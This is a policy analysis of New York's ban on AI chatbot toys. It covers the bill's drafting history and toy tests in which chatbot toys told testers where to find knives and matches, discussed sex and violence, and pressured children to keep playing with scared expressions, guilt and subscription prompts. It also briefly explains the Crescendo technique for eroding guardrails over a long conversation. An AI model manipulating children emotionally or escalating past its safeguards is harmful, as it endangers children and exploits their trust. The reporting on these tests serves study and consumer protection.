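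The text could change before the ban begins. A New York governor has to sign or veto an ordinary bill as a whole, so governors often sign a bill in exchange for lawmakers' promise to pass a second one, called a chapter amendment, that revises it, sometimes heavily. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes how Hochul agreed in December 2025 to sign the RAISE Act, a law on companies that develop advanced AI, only after legislators accepted what was essentially a rewrite based on a California law.

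Neither Hughes nor FingerLakes1.com's *Hochul signs five-year ban on AI chatbot toys in New York* mentions a deal of this kind for the toy ban. Lawmakers could still amend the ban when they return in January 2027. Replacing "an operator" in section 1802 with "any person" would remove most of the doubt about whether the ban covers shops, and defining a violation would remove most of the doubt about the penalty.

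State rules seem less likely to settle these questions. The toy ban permits "any rule or regulation necessary" to put it into effect, and officials may start on such rules before February, but it doesn't name an agency to write them. The October law, in contrast, expressly gives the attorney general the power to write rules and requires a website for complaints. The attorney general could still publish informal guidance on how her office reads the toy ban. The guidance would not bind a court, but shops would learn from it whether she considers them operators. The reports of the signing mention no rules or guidance, so for now retailers can rely only on the text of the law.

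## How the bill changed and why Hochul signed it

Lawmakers turned the idea of a toy ban into a finished bill in about three months. Along the way they dropped a study of the toys' effects on children from the bill and rewrote the enforcement clause, which now leaves shops unsure of their legal position. Hochul's office took no position on the idea in March, and she signed the bill in November.

### From a panel discussion to a Harlem toy store

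Gounardes, a Democrat from southern Brooklyn, announced his plan on March 8, 2026, at a panel on AI. Route Fifty's *New York lawmaker wants moratorium on sale of AI chatbot-enabled kids’ toys* (2026) reported that his staff was still settling the details and that he didn't yet know who would sponsor the bill in the Assembly, the lower house of the state legislature. A spokesperson for Hochul said she would review any bill that passed both houses. Governors' offices often say this about unfinished bills, so it doesn't show that she disliked the idea. The industry group Tech:NYC wanted the state to pass a general data privacy law first.

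Gounardes introduced his bill, S.9408, two days later. Assemblymember Rebecca Kassay, a Democrat from Port Jefferson on Long Island, introduced the Assembly version, A.11144, on April 24. The two bills carry the same drafting code, which indicates they began with the same text.

The Assembly then amended its version twice. The first amendment, on May 8, removed the study, and the second, on May 14, removed a clause meant to protect the rest of the law if a court struck down part of it. FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page *A 11144* (2026) gives the dates, and the New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A11144B* (2026) contains the successive versions.

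Both houses must pass the same text for a New York bill to become law, so Gounardes's bill had to change as well. The Senate appears to have followed the Assembly, because its amended bill has a later drafting code than either of the Assembly's amended versions. If so, the study was removed from Kassay's bill first.

The Senate passed the bill on June 2. The same day, the Assembly substituted Gounardes's bill for Kassay's, a routine step that lets both houses vote on the same bill. The Assembly passed it before the session ended that month, according to City & State's *It was a pretty good year for regulating AI in New York* (2026).

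At least one senator, Patrick Gallivan, a Republican from western New York, voted against the bill, according to *Senator Gallivan's Votes for June 1 & 2, 2026* (Ranney, 2026). The list gives short reasons for many of his no votes, but none for this one. Gounardes's announcement of the Senate vote doesn't include the count. FastDemocracy's page on the Assembly bill doesn't list any votes either, though the Assembly's final vote wouldn't normally appear there because members voted on the Senate bill.

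One no vote is little evidence of how much opposition there was. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026) reported that on June 5 the Assembly unanimously passed a related bill, which put broader restrictions on chatbots that talk to minors. That suggests there was not much opposition to the toy ban, though a member could support limits on what chatbots do and still object to banning a product outright.

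Hochul signed the toy ban on November 24, almost six months after the Senate vote, at Grandma's Place, a book and toy store in Harlem. New York's legislature sends bills to the governor in batches over the rest of the year, and the governor's time to act on a bill starts only when it arrives, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean she hesitated.

### What changed between the drafts

Only the provisions around the ban changed between the first draft and the signed law. Both versions forbade the same five acts for five years and used the same definition of a chatbot toy.

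| Provision | First draft, March 10 | Signed law |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the ban | 60th day after signing | 90th day after signing |
| State study | Report from four officials within four years | None |
| Whom the attorney general can sue | Any person or business that breaks the law | An operator |
| When the attorney general can sue | After a violation | After a violation, or when one is about to happen |
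| Maximum penalty | $15,000 a day for each violation | The same |
| Severability clause | Yes | No |

The new enforcement clause covers fewer kinds of defendant, but it lets the state act before a sale. That is a gain for the state, because a court order does more good before toys ship than after families have bought them.

The narrowing may have been an accident. A drafter could have copied the enforcement clause of the 2025 AI companion law, including the word "operator", without considering toy shops. That possibility weakens the argument that lawmakers meant to protect shops.

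A severability clause tells judges to keep the rest of a law if they strike down one part. Removing the clause from this bill probably has a limited effect, because New York courts can still keep the valid part of a law if they think lawmakers would have wanted that. The law is also so short that if a court struck down the entire ban, nothing worth keeping would remain. The clause would have been more useful if a judge had objected only to part of the ban, such as its application to sellers in other states.

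The longer delay gives companies another month to sell or move their stock. Under the first draft, a bill signed on November 24 would have taken effect on January 23, still too late for the holidays. Hochul's signing date mattered more. If she had signed by August 29, the ban would have covered the Friday after Thanksgiving even with the 90-day delay.

### The study that lawmakers removed

The first draft, which Kassay introduced unchanged in the New York State Assembly, called for a report on the "potential risks and benefits" of chatbot toys. It required the secretary of state, the commissioner of mental health, the attorney general and the head of the state's Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust to write the report, send it to the governor and legislative leaders, and publish it online.

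The draft listed 14 topics and let the officials add others. The main questions were:

- whether the toys have educational value;
- whether children become attached to them or dependent on them, and whether the toys replace time with people;
- how the risks and benefits differ between stages of childhood;
- whether parental controls work, whether parents can find their way around them, and how many parents use them;
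- how the toys handle unsuitable subjects, and how they respond when a child seems to be in danger;
- what the toys record, including background conversation, who receives the data and how well companies protect it; and
- how companies make money from the toys, including through subscriptions and virtual currencies.

This list was fairly even-handed. It began with educational value, the main benefit makers promise, and covered good and bad effects at different ages. A study of these questions could have found, for example, that a talking toy helps eight-year-olds practice a language but confuses three-year-olds, and lawmakers could then have set an age limit.

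Answering some of the questions requires information that only the companies have. An outside researcher can test whether a time limit works, but usually can't find out how many parents switch it on. The draft gave the officials no new power to demand such figures, but a toy company would have had good reason to cooperate with the people advising the state on whether to let its products back on the market.

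Under the law's current start date, the report would have been due by February 22, 2031, a year before the ban expires. Lawmakers would have had a full session to decide whether to renew the ban, replace it with safety rules or let it end.

The bill that the New York State Assembly passed and Hochul signed has three sections, which cover definitions, the ban and enforcement. It does not require a study or create a task force. Lawmakers also deleted the definitions of "data analytics" and "AI model training", which the draft used only to describe what officials should investigate.

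Several June descriptions of the bill are therefore wrong. MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* reported that the toys would be off the market while a task force studied how they affect children's development. The mistake is understandable because it also appears in Gounardes's own announcement. The New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes' Moratorium on AI Chatbot Toys Passes State Senate* (2026) gives the amended bill's number but says that a task force from the same four offices will study the risks. Gounardes's staff may have reused background notes from the first draft.

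Neither the amended bills nor the announcement explains why the study was removed. Money is one possible reason, since the draft gave four offices several years of work but no funding. Lawmakers may also have thought that the governor could order a study without a law, or that four years was too slow for a technology that changes every few months. These are guesses, and each would better justify changing the study than dropping it.

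### Does the pause still make sense?

Gounardes compared the toys to "Living Doll", a 1963 episode of *The Twilight Zone* about a talking doll named Talky Tina. He accused technology companies of putting profits ahead of children's safety and said that a pause would let experts study the toys' effects and create protections "before more damage is done".

The background notes to his announcement give more specific reasons, including emotional dependence, less time with other people, unsuitable replies and the recording of family conversations. Another objection in the notes is to how the toys make money. A company can encourage a child to treat a toy as a friend who is always available, then cut off the conversation when the free hours run out. This could upset a child more than a paywall in a video game would, and the parents may feel they have to pay.

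Kassay gave a more general reason when Hochul signed the bill. She said consumer protections had to keep up with fast-changing technology, Hughes reported. Pluribus News' *New York passes 5-year ban on AI toys* named privacy and emotional health as lawmakers' main concerns.

The sponsors defended the ban partly as a way to protect children. If chatbot toys harm children, selling fewer of them will reduce the harm, even if nobody studies the toys in the meantime. A lawmaker who thinks the risk is serious and the benefit small can support a ban for that reason alone. But Gounardes also presented the pause as a way to learn enough to write good rules, and the law doesn't require a study or do anything else to produce that knowledge.

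No one has the job of doing the research under the signed law, and Hughes's report of the signing mentions no replacement for the dropped study. Several groups could still do parts of it:

- **The governor's agencies.** Hochul could tell the secretary of state and the mental health commissioner to carry out most of the original plan. She could only invite the attorney general to join, because New Yorkers elect the attorney general separately.
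- **The attorney general.** Her staff will examine some toys to enforce the ban. But they need to know whether a toy is an AI companion, which is a different question from whether it harms children.
- **Lawmakers.** Committees can hold hearings without a new law, and the Senate's technology committee opened the 2026 session with one on AI. A hearing collects testimony from people who already have views, so it works best after somebody else has done the research.
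- **Universities and consumer groups.** They have already produced most of the public evidence, but they choose their own questions and depend on their own funding.

Research on long-term effects would need to start early. Researchers can test what a toy says about matches in an afternoon, but they would need four years and a comparison group of similar children without the toy to find out whether three-year-olds who talk to one every day have more trouble making friends at seven. If nobody starts until 2030, lawmakers will have to rely on short-term studies, much as they did in 2026.

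The ban could make some of this research harder in New York, because it has no exception for research. Suppose a university wanted to give talking bears to 100 families in Rochester and compare their children with children in 100 other families. Handing out the bears would probably count as distributing them. The state might be unable to penalize the university, which isn't an operator unless it runs the chatbot itself, but university lawyers tend to object to studies that break the law. Researchers could avoid the problem by recruiting families who already own a toy. But those families chose to buy one, so any difference between their children and others might have existed beforehand. Running the experiment in another state would be simpler.

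Toy makers also have no way to earn an exemption. Gounardes's notes say that the toys "have not yet been proven safe" for children, which suggests that the makers should have to prove it. Drug approval works roughly this way, with a company running trials and a regulator deciding whether the results are good enough. But New York's law doesn't assign a regulator to judge the evidence or set a standard for companies to meet. Even a maker with strong evidence that its toy is safe would have to wait until 2032 or persuade the legislature to change the law.

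The ban gives New York time, and its expiration date gives lawmakers a reason to return to the subject. But they aren't obliged to act, and a later legislature could let the ban expire without doing anything more.

Lawmakers could fix much of this with a short amendment when they return in January 2027. They could restore and fund the study, and let researchers give the toys to families who agree to take part. An interim report after two years would also help, since the toys on sale in 2031 may be very different from today's.

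### Hochul's reasons

Hochul presented the signing partly as advice to holiday shoppers, because the ban would start too late to protect them. In remarks Hughes quotes, she warned parents that some toys were "saying harmful things, planting ideas" and using explicit language, and that children were hearing this from "a toy that you trust with your child". Hughes reports her warning alongside PIRG's November tests, which also found toys that acted upset when a child had to leave and toys that could record voices or scan faces.

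Her point about trust helps explain why the state would treat a toy more strictly than a phone. A chatbot on a phone can say the same harmful things, but most parents know that a phone can show a child almost anything. Many would leave a four-year-old alone in a bedroom with a stuffed rabbit without worrying. They may never hear what a chatbot inside it says, and a child that young may not know to tell them.

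It is less clear that this reason requires a complete ban. Parents can't inspect the wiring in an electric toy either, so they rely on safety standards and product testing. A similar system for chatbot toys might restore the trust Hochul described. The sponsors would reply that no adequate standard exists yet and that children shouldn't be test subjects while someone writes one. That is a reasonable argument for a pause, but it again depends on someone writing the standard.

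The ban covers only companion toys, which fits the sponsors' worry about emotional dependence much better than Hochul's concern about toys saying harmful things. Her concern would support a broader ban, or content rules for every toy with a chatbot.

### The ban in Hochul's wider AI plans

Hochul was already pursuing limits on chatbots for children before Gounardes proposed the toy ban. Her January 2026 agenda included switching off certain chatbot features for children, checking users' ages on more platforms and letting parents limit their children's spending, according to Axios' *Spotlight on New York* (2026). Axios' list doesn't include a toy ban, which seems to have come from the legislature, but the ban fit her existing work on children's online safety.

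The ban also suited Hochul's campaign. In June, Bloomberg Government described reining in large technology companies as a key part of her bid for reelection in November. City & State reported that her Republican opponent, Bruce Blakeman, made heavy use of AI in his campaign messages. Hochul signed the October law on children's chatbots six days before the election, but she signed the toy ban three weeks after the election. Appealing to voters therefore can't fully explain why she signed the ban, though it continued a theme of her campaign.

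At the same news conference, Hochul said she would use her January 2027 State of the State address to propose new safety standards for the most advanced AI models. According to Hughes, the standards would place independent experts inside AI companies to check compliance and require that humans stay in control of the technology. They are aimed at developers of powerful models, so they probably wouldn't apply directly to a small company that makes talking bears. They could affect the companies that rent their models to toy makers, depending on what Hochul proposes and how much of it the legislature accepts.

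## What the toys said when they were tested

Adults who test chatbot toys have repeatedly got them to talk about sex, describe violence or say where in a house to find dangerous objects. Some toys do much better than others. FoloToy's bear Kumma gave the worst answers in PIRG's November 2025 test but did well a year later, while the Alilo bunny failed in both years. These tests prove that a toy on sale can say such things, but nobody has measured how often a child hears them at home.

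### PIRG's first test

*Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) reports on four toys that PIRG bought: Curio's rocket Grok, FoloToy's Kumma, the Miko 3 robot and the Robot MINI, a small plastic robot from the online retailer Little Learners. The Robot MINI couldn't stay connected to the internet long enough to work, so the results cover only the other three.

The researchers set the user's age to five on Grok and Miko 3. Kumma had no age setting. They asked the toys about household objects that can hurt a child (guns, knives, matches, pills and plastic bags) and about sex, drugs and violence. They raised the mature subjects both early in a conversation and in sessions lasting ten minutes to an hour. They also examined privacy, parental controls and features that keep a child playing, such as replies that discourage leaving.

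| Toy | Dangerous household objects | Mature subjects, short chats | Mature subjects, long chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | Avoided most questions, but said where to look for plastic bags | Usually changed the subject | Kept to its limits |
| Miko 3 | Avoided most questions, but said where to look for plastic bags and matches | Usually told the user to ask an adult | Forgot too quickly for a long chat |
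| Kumma | Said where to look for knives, pills, matches and plastic bags | Gave some information, then changed the subject | Discussed many sexual topics in detail |

When a researcher asked Kumma about knives, the bear said to ask an adult but also listed places where they are likely to be kept. The danger of that answer is easy to overstate, since most five-year-olds already know which drawer holds the knives and the toy's list was only a guess. But a parent who heard the question would want to know why the child was asking, and would probably go and look.

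Kumma ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, but its owners could choose other models on a website. The explicit sexual talk came from OpenAI's model. Kumma explained how to light a match after the researchers switched it to a model from the French company Mistral, so that result is evidence about Mistral's model and FoloToy's guardrails. Short accounts of the test often don't separate the two results.

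The sexual talk was the most serious failure. In the longer sessions, a researcher would raise one sexual topic, and the bear would discuss it in growing detail and then bring up others. Murray and colleagues accept that a child is unlikely to ask the researcher's questions, and in one session the researcher was fairly persistent. But because the bear added topics that nobody had raised, a child who repeated one sexual word from the school bus might hear several more.

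Miko 3 had a milder failure that any child could have triggered on the first day. The robot sometimes misheard "Hey Miko" as "CS GO", the abbreviation of a shooting game meant for players aged 17 and over. When a researcher asked it to dance, it described a way for players to celebrate in the game. This happened to several researchers, including when the age was set to five. The reply did no harm, since the robot never mentioned the game's violence.

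Whether an answer is unsuitable also depends on the family. All three toys would discuss religion, and Miko 3 told its supposed five-year-old user that the Bible mixed history and imagination. Some parents would be happy with that answer, while others would find it more upsetting than the one about plastic bags. Curio sells Grok for children from 3 to 12, which makes suitability even harder to judge.

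Even the better results are provisional, and Murray and colleagues call what they published "simply a sample". They also mention a *New York Times* article in which an acquaintance of the reporter got another Curio toy to say where to find bleach, knives, matches and guns, though this took more aggressive prompting than a small child is likely to manage.

### FoloToy's audit and the December follow-up

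When FoloToy took Kumma off the market in November 2025, it also suspended sales of its other AI toys. The Daily Signal's *‘Trouble in Toyland’ Sounds Alarm on AI Toys* (2025) describes a toy maker, evidently FoloToy, that suspended sales to carry out a safety audit.

The bear was back on sale when PIRG published a follow-up in December 2025, so the audit can't have taken long. Ars Technica reported that Kumma no longer explained how to light matches or talked about sexual practices, the two subjects that had made the news. This doesn't show that FoloToy had improved the guardrails in general, because a company can block the topics in a published report without changing anything else. Testing for a general improvement would require new questions.

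The same month, PIRG researchers got a second toy, the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, to discuss sexual topics in detail, as Landymore reported in *Another AI-Powered Children’s Toy Just Got Caught Having Wildly Inappropriate Conversations*. Alilo told NBC News that it was "conducting a rigorous and detailed review and verification process".

Before the November report came out, OpenAI told PIRG that it gave companies tools for detecting harmful content and monitored its services for violations. Murray and colleagues pointed out that toy companies might not be using those tools. Kumma's long sexual conversations suggest that FoloToy either wasn't using them or had set them up badly.

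### Seven toys in November 2026

PIRG tested seven toys for its 2026 report, and Daily Voice names five of them: the GoLabs AI Panda, the Alilo bunny, Kumma, Curio's Grok and Ropet's robotic pet. The panda and the bunny both gave sexually explicit answers and told researchers where to find dangerous objects, and their filters became less reliable as the conversations went on.

The panda, a $120 stuffed animal, gave a researcher a list of ten places in a house to look for knives. On another occasion it explained how to light a match, with some safety advice. The list may be so long because developers train general-purpose chatbots to be thorough, since adults usually want a full answer. A model without good guardrails will be just as thorough with a child.

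The bunny failed for the second year in a row. It gave explicit sexual advice and said where to find knives, bleach, batteries and plastic bags. About the bags, it added, "Let's try checking those spots." This seems worse than anything Kumma said about household objects in 2025, because Kumma at least told the child to find an adult.

The second failure also showed that Alilo's review had not worked. "Whatever fix Alilo put in place has proven insufficient," PIRG wrote. The company may have fixed the exact conversations from 2025 and missed similar ones, or it may have changed very little. PIRG's results can't show which, but the difference shouldn't matter to a parent choosing a toy.

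Kumma, in contrast, cut off unsuitable conversations, even during longer chats. This result is better evidence of a real improvement than the December retest because it came a year later and covered the long conversations in which the bear had originally failed. FoloToy may have written better filters or changed the model.

A test can miss rare failures. If Kumma still gave unsuitable answers to 6% of difficult questions, a tester who asked 50 such questions would have about a one-in-twenty chance of seeing no failures. Kumma's result is good, but it doesn't guarantee to parents that the bear will always answer suitably.

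Daily Voice reports no unsuitable talk from Grok or the Ropet toy. PIRG's complaints about them concerned listening and, in Ropet's case, unexpected photographs.

At least two of the seven toys gave unsuitable answers, and perhaps more did. *AI-Powered “Safe Roleplay” Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes PIRG's summary, in which "some" toys discussed sexual topics while "others" gave instructions on finding dangerous objects or lighting a match. Read literally, that refers to different toys, but Daily Voice attributes both failures to the panda and the bunny.

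Two in seven would be a poor estimate for the whole market because PIRG didn't choose its toys at random. The result is more useful for deciding about a particular product, and retailers used it that way. Amazon, Walmart and Macy's pulled the toys that the report had flagged, according to *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* (Belsky, 2026).

### Why guardrails weaken in long conversations

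Long conversations caused trouble in both of PIRG's tests, and AI companies know about the problem. Murray and colleagues quote OpenAI's August 2025 statement that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". This is good evidence, because OpenAI can see far more conversations than any outside tester and has little reason to invent a fault in its own product.

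Part of the explanation is probably that the toy maker's instructions lose influence as the conversation gets longer. Say the instructions run to 150 words and each exchange adds 60. The instructions make up about 70% of what the model receives in the first exchange, but only about 2% after a hundred exchanges. A model doesn't weigh text simply by its length, and developers train it to give such instructions priority, but the recent conversation still strongly influences the next reply.

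The model's own replies add to the problem because they become part of the text it continues. If a toy bear has already answered three slightly grown-up questions, a fourth answer fits the conversation better than a sudden refusal. Users can exploit this with a technique called Crescendo, which Microsoft researchers described in 2024. The user starts with harmless questions and approaches a forbidden subject in small steps, often by referring to what the model has just said. Murray and colleagues link to that work.

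A six-year-old won't plan an attack of this kind, but a rambling conversation can drift in the same way. One of PIRG's conversations with Kumma moved from a children's cartoon to ideas for a date before the researcher raised a sexual topic. A filter that reads one sentence at a time can miss this drift, because a question like "What do they do after that?" is innocent when it's about a picnic but may not be once the subject has changed.

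Longer conversations would produce more failures even if the guardrails never weakened, because every reply is another chance to fail. If each reply had a 1% chance of being unsuitable, a child would have about a 10% chance of hearing at least one unsuitable reply in a chat of ten replies, and about a 63% chance in a chat of a hundred.

PIRG's results don't separate these effects, because in the long sessions with Kumma the researchers also asked about more explicit subjects and sometimes pressed harder. A better experiment would ask a toy the same question in the first minute of dozens of conversations and after half an hour of harmless talk in dozens of others. If the toy failed more often in the second group, length would be the likely cause.

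A toy can avoid some of this by not retaining what was said earlier. In 2025, Miko 3 seemed to treat almost every sentence as the start of a new conversation, though it had a chat mode that retained a few exchanges. When a researcher told it his favorite color and immediately asked what it was, the robot couldn't answer. Murray and colleagues noted that this might make the robot less engaging, but that it also left fewer ways for unsuitable subjects to come up.

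A maker that removes a toy's memory to escape New York's ban may also make the toy's guardrails somewhat more reliable. The improvement has limits, because some failures hardly depend on memory, such as when Miko 3 told a supposed five-year-old where matches might be.

Forgetting is a crude solution. The maker's software can instead repeat the instructions with every exchange, end a conversation after a few minutes, or have a second model check the whole conversation for drift. Kumma's 2026 results suggest that a toy can hold a long chat without its guardrails failing, at least on the subjects PIRG tried.

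### NBC News's tests

In November 2026, NBC News published its own investigation, in which it tested the Contixo AI Pixie-Paw, a plush cat that came with a promise of "storytelling, learning & safe roleplay" for children as young as three. According to Tangermann, the cat gave graphic accounts of mass killings and sexual violence in Myanmar, and of the Soviet massacre of Polish prisoners in the Second World War.

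These events happened. A teenager with a history assignment might need to read about them, and a chatbot for adults would be worse if it refused to discuss them. The cat's mistake was answering a small child as if she were an adult, which a filter for obscene words could easily miss.

Other toys in the investigation failed in less alarming ways. Some switched from English to Mandarin without warning, so a parent listening from the next room may not be able to follow the conversation. Some struggled to spell "apple", which makes them poor tutors.

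Tangermann doesn't give the number of toys or the wording of NBC's questions, so it's hard to know how far the testers led the cat to its answers. They probably asked fairly directly, since one quoted reply defines a term for a sexual crime, which suggests that somebody had asked what it meant. A three-year-old wouldn't know to ask that, though an older brother might.

NBC had run a similar investigation in 2025 and, Tangermann writes, came to almost identical conclusions. The similar findings suggest that the industry as a whole hadn't solved the problem in the year between, even if individual makers had made progress. After NBC contacted Walmart, Target and Macy's in 2026, they agreed to remove the cat from their online stores.

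### Where the 27% comes from

In its January 2026 assessment, Common Sense Media rated 27% of the toy replies it examined as inappropriate. The figure describes only those replies, so it would be a mistake to treat it as the share of inappropriate replies in ordinary play.

The researchers tested Curio's Grem, Bondu and Miko 3, using accounts with stated ages from 6 to 13. They spoke to the toys aloud, sometimes asking prepared questions to see how a toy handled a particular situation and sometimes playing with it freely. They judged the replies against Common Sense Media's standards for what suits a child of a given age.

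The 27% is presumably the number of replies the researchers rated unsuitable divided by the number they rated. The assessment gives neither number. It also doesn't explain how the researchers chose which replies to rate, or give separate figures for the three toys.

The mix of questions could greatly change the result. Suppose the researchers rated 200 replies, 150 to difficult questions and 50 from ordinary play. If 54 of the replies to difficult questions were unsuitable and none of those from ordinary play were, the total would be 27%. A child who never asked a difficult question would then hear nothing unsuitable. A toy that said something unsuitable in 27% of its replies, whatever the child talked about, would get the same result.

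The category is also broad. It includes replies about self-harm, drugs and mature subjects, as well as risky advice, unsafe role play and poor personal boundaries. When a tester using a six-year-old's account asked Bondu about "four twenty", the toy explained the number's connection with cannabis. The answer was correct, and most first-graders would probably have soon forgotten it.

A conversation with Miko 3 was more worrying. A tester using an account set up for an eight-year-old said they loved jumping, mentioned jumping from a bunk bed, and asked where else to try. The robot's suggestions included the roof, followed by a reminder to be safe. The tester steered the conversation gently, but plenty of eight-year-olds say they like jumping off things. This exchange is the best example in any of these tests of a dangerous reply to something a child might really say.

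When a tester, again using an eight-year-old's account, made a series of statements about self-harm, the Bondu toy responded appropriately and flagged the conversation for a parent. In the exchange that followed, it gave guidance about hazardous household chemicals and flagged nothing. Such information might be acceptable in another conversation, but the earlier statements about self-harm made it dangerous in this one. A filter therefore has to take the earlier parts of a conversation into account.

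The toys did usually contradict openly stated stereotypes, often with a reminder to be kind. Similarly, in PIRG's first test, the toys mostly dodged blunt questions about mature subjects early in a conversation. Makers seem to have prepared for the obvious cases, and the failures come from indirect questions, long conversations and facts that are unsuitable only for young children.

A Curio spokeswoman told Education Week that the company had worked with an outside organization that takes part in a federal program, to make sure its toy followed good practice for children's online safety. She also thanked Common Sense Media for raising the questions. The makers of Bondu and Miko 3 didn't respond to Education Week. CapRadio's *Study warns AI toys pose unacceptable risks to young children* (2026) reports that Curio also said it supported clearer industry standards, including independent evaluation.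 Independent evaluation would help a good deal if the evaluators published how many replies they had rated.

### What parents report

Parents reported far fewer problems than the testers found. In the poll that accompanied the assessment, 4% of parents whose children used AI toys said that a toy had said something inappropriate, and another 33% weren't sure.

Common Sense Media's 27% is a share of replies, while the 4% is a share of parents, so the two can't be compared directly. A toy that said something unsuitable once in a thousand replies could still do so at least once in most homes over a year. Common Sense Media nevertheless compares the two figures and concludes that the actual rate is much higher than parents think.

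The ages don't match well either. The poll covered parents of children up to 8, while the test accounts belonged to imaginary children from 6 to 13. The question about inappropriate remarks went only to families who used the toys, and there may not have been many such families. If 150 parents were asked, for example, 4% would be six people.

The poll still gives a reason to doubt that the 27% describes normal use. If every reply had a 27% chance of being unsuitable, regardless of what came before, about 96% of ten-reply conversations would contain at least one unsuitable reply. Nearly every child with a toy would hear something unsuitable almost every day. It is hard to believe that only 4% of parents would have noticed, even with many of them out of the room.

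However, the true share of affected families is probably above 4%. Parents can only report what they overheard or what their child told them, and a four-year-old may not realize that a remark was strange. The large "not sure" group fits this explanation. Some families may also have owned the toy for only a few weeks. Parents and professional reviewers don't always agree about what is unsuitable, so some parents may have dismissed a remark that reviewers would have marked down.

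The poll mostly asked parents what they wanted and feared, and owners' reports are only a small part of it. Unsuitable talk from the toys, which has produced most of the headlines, worried 74% of parents, including 48% who were very or extremely concerned. Slightly more parents worried about the toys collecting personal information (83%), about hacking (80%) and, as Common Sense Media reported separately, about setting limits on a child's use (79%).

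The poll also found that 42% of parents wanted a toy to save no data, and that 63% expected AI toys to affect the time their children spent on traditional play. Makers are selling companionship, but only 22% wanted an AI toy to be a companion, and 56% specifically didn't. Common Sense Media's *AI in the Toy Box* (2026) puts the share who wanted a companion slightly lower, at "nearly one in five", perhaps because the poll asked about friendship in more than one way.

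Researchers could better estimate how often the toys say unsuitable things by studying real conversations, in which children ask their own questions. Grem and Bondu give parents written transcripts, so researchers could ask a few hundred families for a month of transcripts, remove the names and rate a random sample of the toys' replies. They would also need to check the transcripts against audio recordings, because Common Sense Media found that some words were missing from the transcripts parents see, with no explanation. Miko 3 provides no transcripts, so families would have to record the robot themselves.

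## Emotional attachment and child development

Many chatbot toys act like friends, and researchers have seen young children hug them and say they love them. Nobody yet knows whether this changes how the children develop. The evidence about the toys is fairly good, but the evidence about children comes from a few small studies, the longest of which lasted two weeks.

### How the toys act like friends

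According to Common Sense Media, a toy can encourage attachment by remembering earlier conversations, using the child's name often, expressing concern or excitement about what she has been doing, and seeming to sympathize with her. Over several weeks, this behavior could easily convince a four-year-old that the toy knows and likes her.

Most of the toys are also presented as friends. In 2025, Murray and colleagues found that Miko's website described the Miko 3 as "built to be your new best friend", and that the box contained a card addressed to "best buddy". In its standard opening line, the Kumma bear called itself "your best AI friend". The Robot MINI worked for only one sentence, in which it greeted "my buddy". The National (2025) reported that PIRG has since said companies should not design or market AI toys as emotional companions for children.

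The toys differed more in how they handled goodbyes. When PIRG's researchers said they had to go, Kumma let them leave and said it would be there whenever they wanted to talk. Grok sometimes wished them a great time, but at other times said "Bummer" and suggested doing something fun together. Miko 3 reacted most strongly. When a researcher asked, "Can I go now?", the robot made a scared expression, put its hands to its face and moved back and forth. It also said it would be very sad if the user left, but this is weaker evidence than the scared expression because a researcher had asked how it would feel.

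When a researcher told Miko 3, "I want to play with my friends," the robot started a nursery-rhyme video. Murray and colleagues couldn't tell whether the company had designed this to keep children from leaving. It may have been a mistake, like one in Common Sense Media's tests, where a tester told Miko 3 they were sitting down next to it and it named a pop song with a similar title. Whatever the reason, a video is an effective way to stop a small child from leaving.

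Common Sense Media's testers also found that the toys agreed to almost any kind of closeness. Miko 3 agreed to talk all night, and when a tester confessed to a crush, it "blushed" and said it wished they could hold hands. When a tester raised a worry about overuse, Bondu replied, "I'm real as your friend." When a tester using a six-year-old's account ignored Bondu, it sent several messages to restart the conversation. The testers were adults trying to elicit problematic responses, and few six-year-olds will confess a crush to a robot, but many will tell one that they love it. Miko 3 responded to "I love you" by saying that their chats made it happy.

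Miko 3 told one PIRG researcher, "You mean a lot to me," even though it has a very poor memory. A toy can therefore encourage attachment without remembering much about the child. This is a weakness in New York's ban, which probably doesn't cover a toy that begs a child to stay but doesn't remember her from one day to the next.

Miko has told US senators that its robots recognize stop commands and signs that a session is ending, but a robot can do this and still act upset when a child leaves. In a letter to the company released by Senator Blackburn's office, lawmakers asked what it had done about the robots' disappointed goodbyes. The letter also cited PIRG's finding that parents could set time limits on Miko's phone app but not on the robot itself.

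### How attachment can make money

Miko 3 gives a child "gems" for every day she plays with it. She can trade them for stickers, and the screen shows her all the stickers she hasn't unlocked yet. Neither Grok nor Kumma had a reward system. After each exchange, Miko 3 also suggests four things to do next. Even if the family hadn't subscribed, the last suggestion was sometimes a Disney or Barbie feature that requires a subscription of $14.99 a month or $99 a year.

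A monthly limit on conversation puts more direct pressure on the family. Some toys allow 30 free hours a month, or about an hour a day. A child who talks for an hour and a quarter a day will run out on the 24th, and her parents must then choose between paying for more time and explaining why the toy she sees as a friend has stopped talking. The allowance is still fairly generous, and some parents might welcome a limit.

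Every conversation costs the company money, so a company that charges a flat monthly fee may not want children to talk for as long as possible. It profits most from a child who talks little but is attached enough that her parents keep renewing. A limit on hours would therefore do little to stop such a company from encouraging attachment.

Common Sense Media goes further and says that companies deliberately design these bonds and that companionship is "the actual business model". Marketing that presents the toys as best friends supports this. It is harder to prove that a company designed any particular reply to encourage attachment, because the reply may come from the model's training and not from the toy company's instructions.

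### The developmental argument

Children aged five and under often treat objects as if they were alive, and the case against companion toys starts from this habit. CapRadio quotes Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media as calling such "magical thinking" normal and good for children when it involves ordinary toys. A boy who puts his teddy bear to bed decides for himself whether the bear is tired, scared or only pretending to sleep. Brookings' *Why AI toys shouldn't make the list this holiday season* (2026) states this as a rule that a good toy is "90% kid and 10% toy".

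A chatbot toy takes over much of the child's part in pretend play. A chatbot bear says whether it is tired, and it may say that it missed the child. The child can't easily treat these statements as his own invention, because the toy made them. Most four-year-olds can see that a plush rocket isn't a person, so Common Sense Media's claim that children of five and under "cannot reliably distinguish AI from real people" seems too strong if taken literally. Children that age are more likely to be confused about whether the rocket has feelings, and a rocket that says it is sad gives them a reason to think it does.

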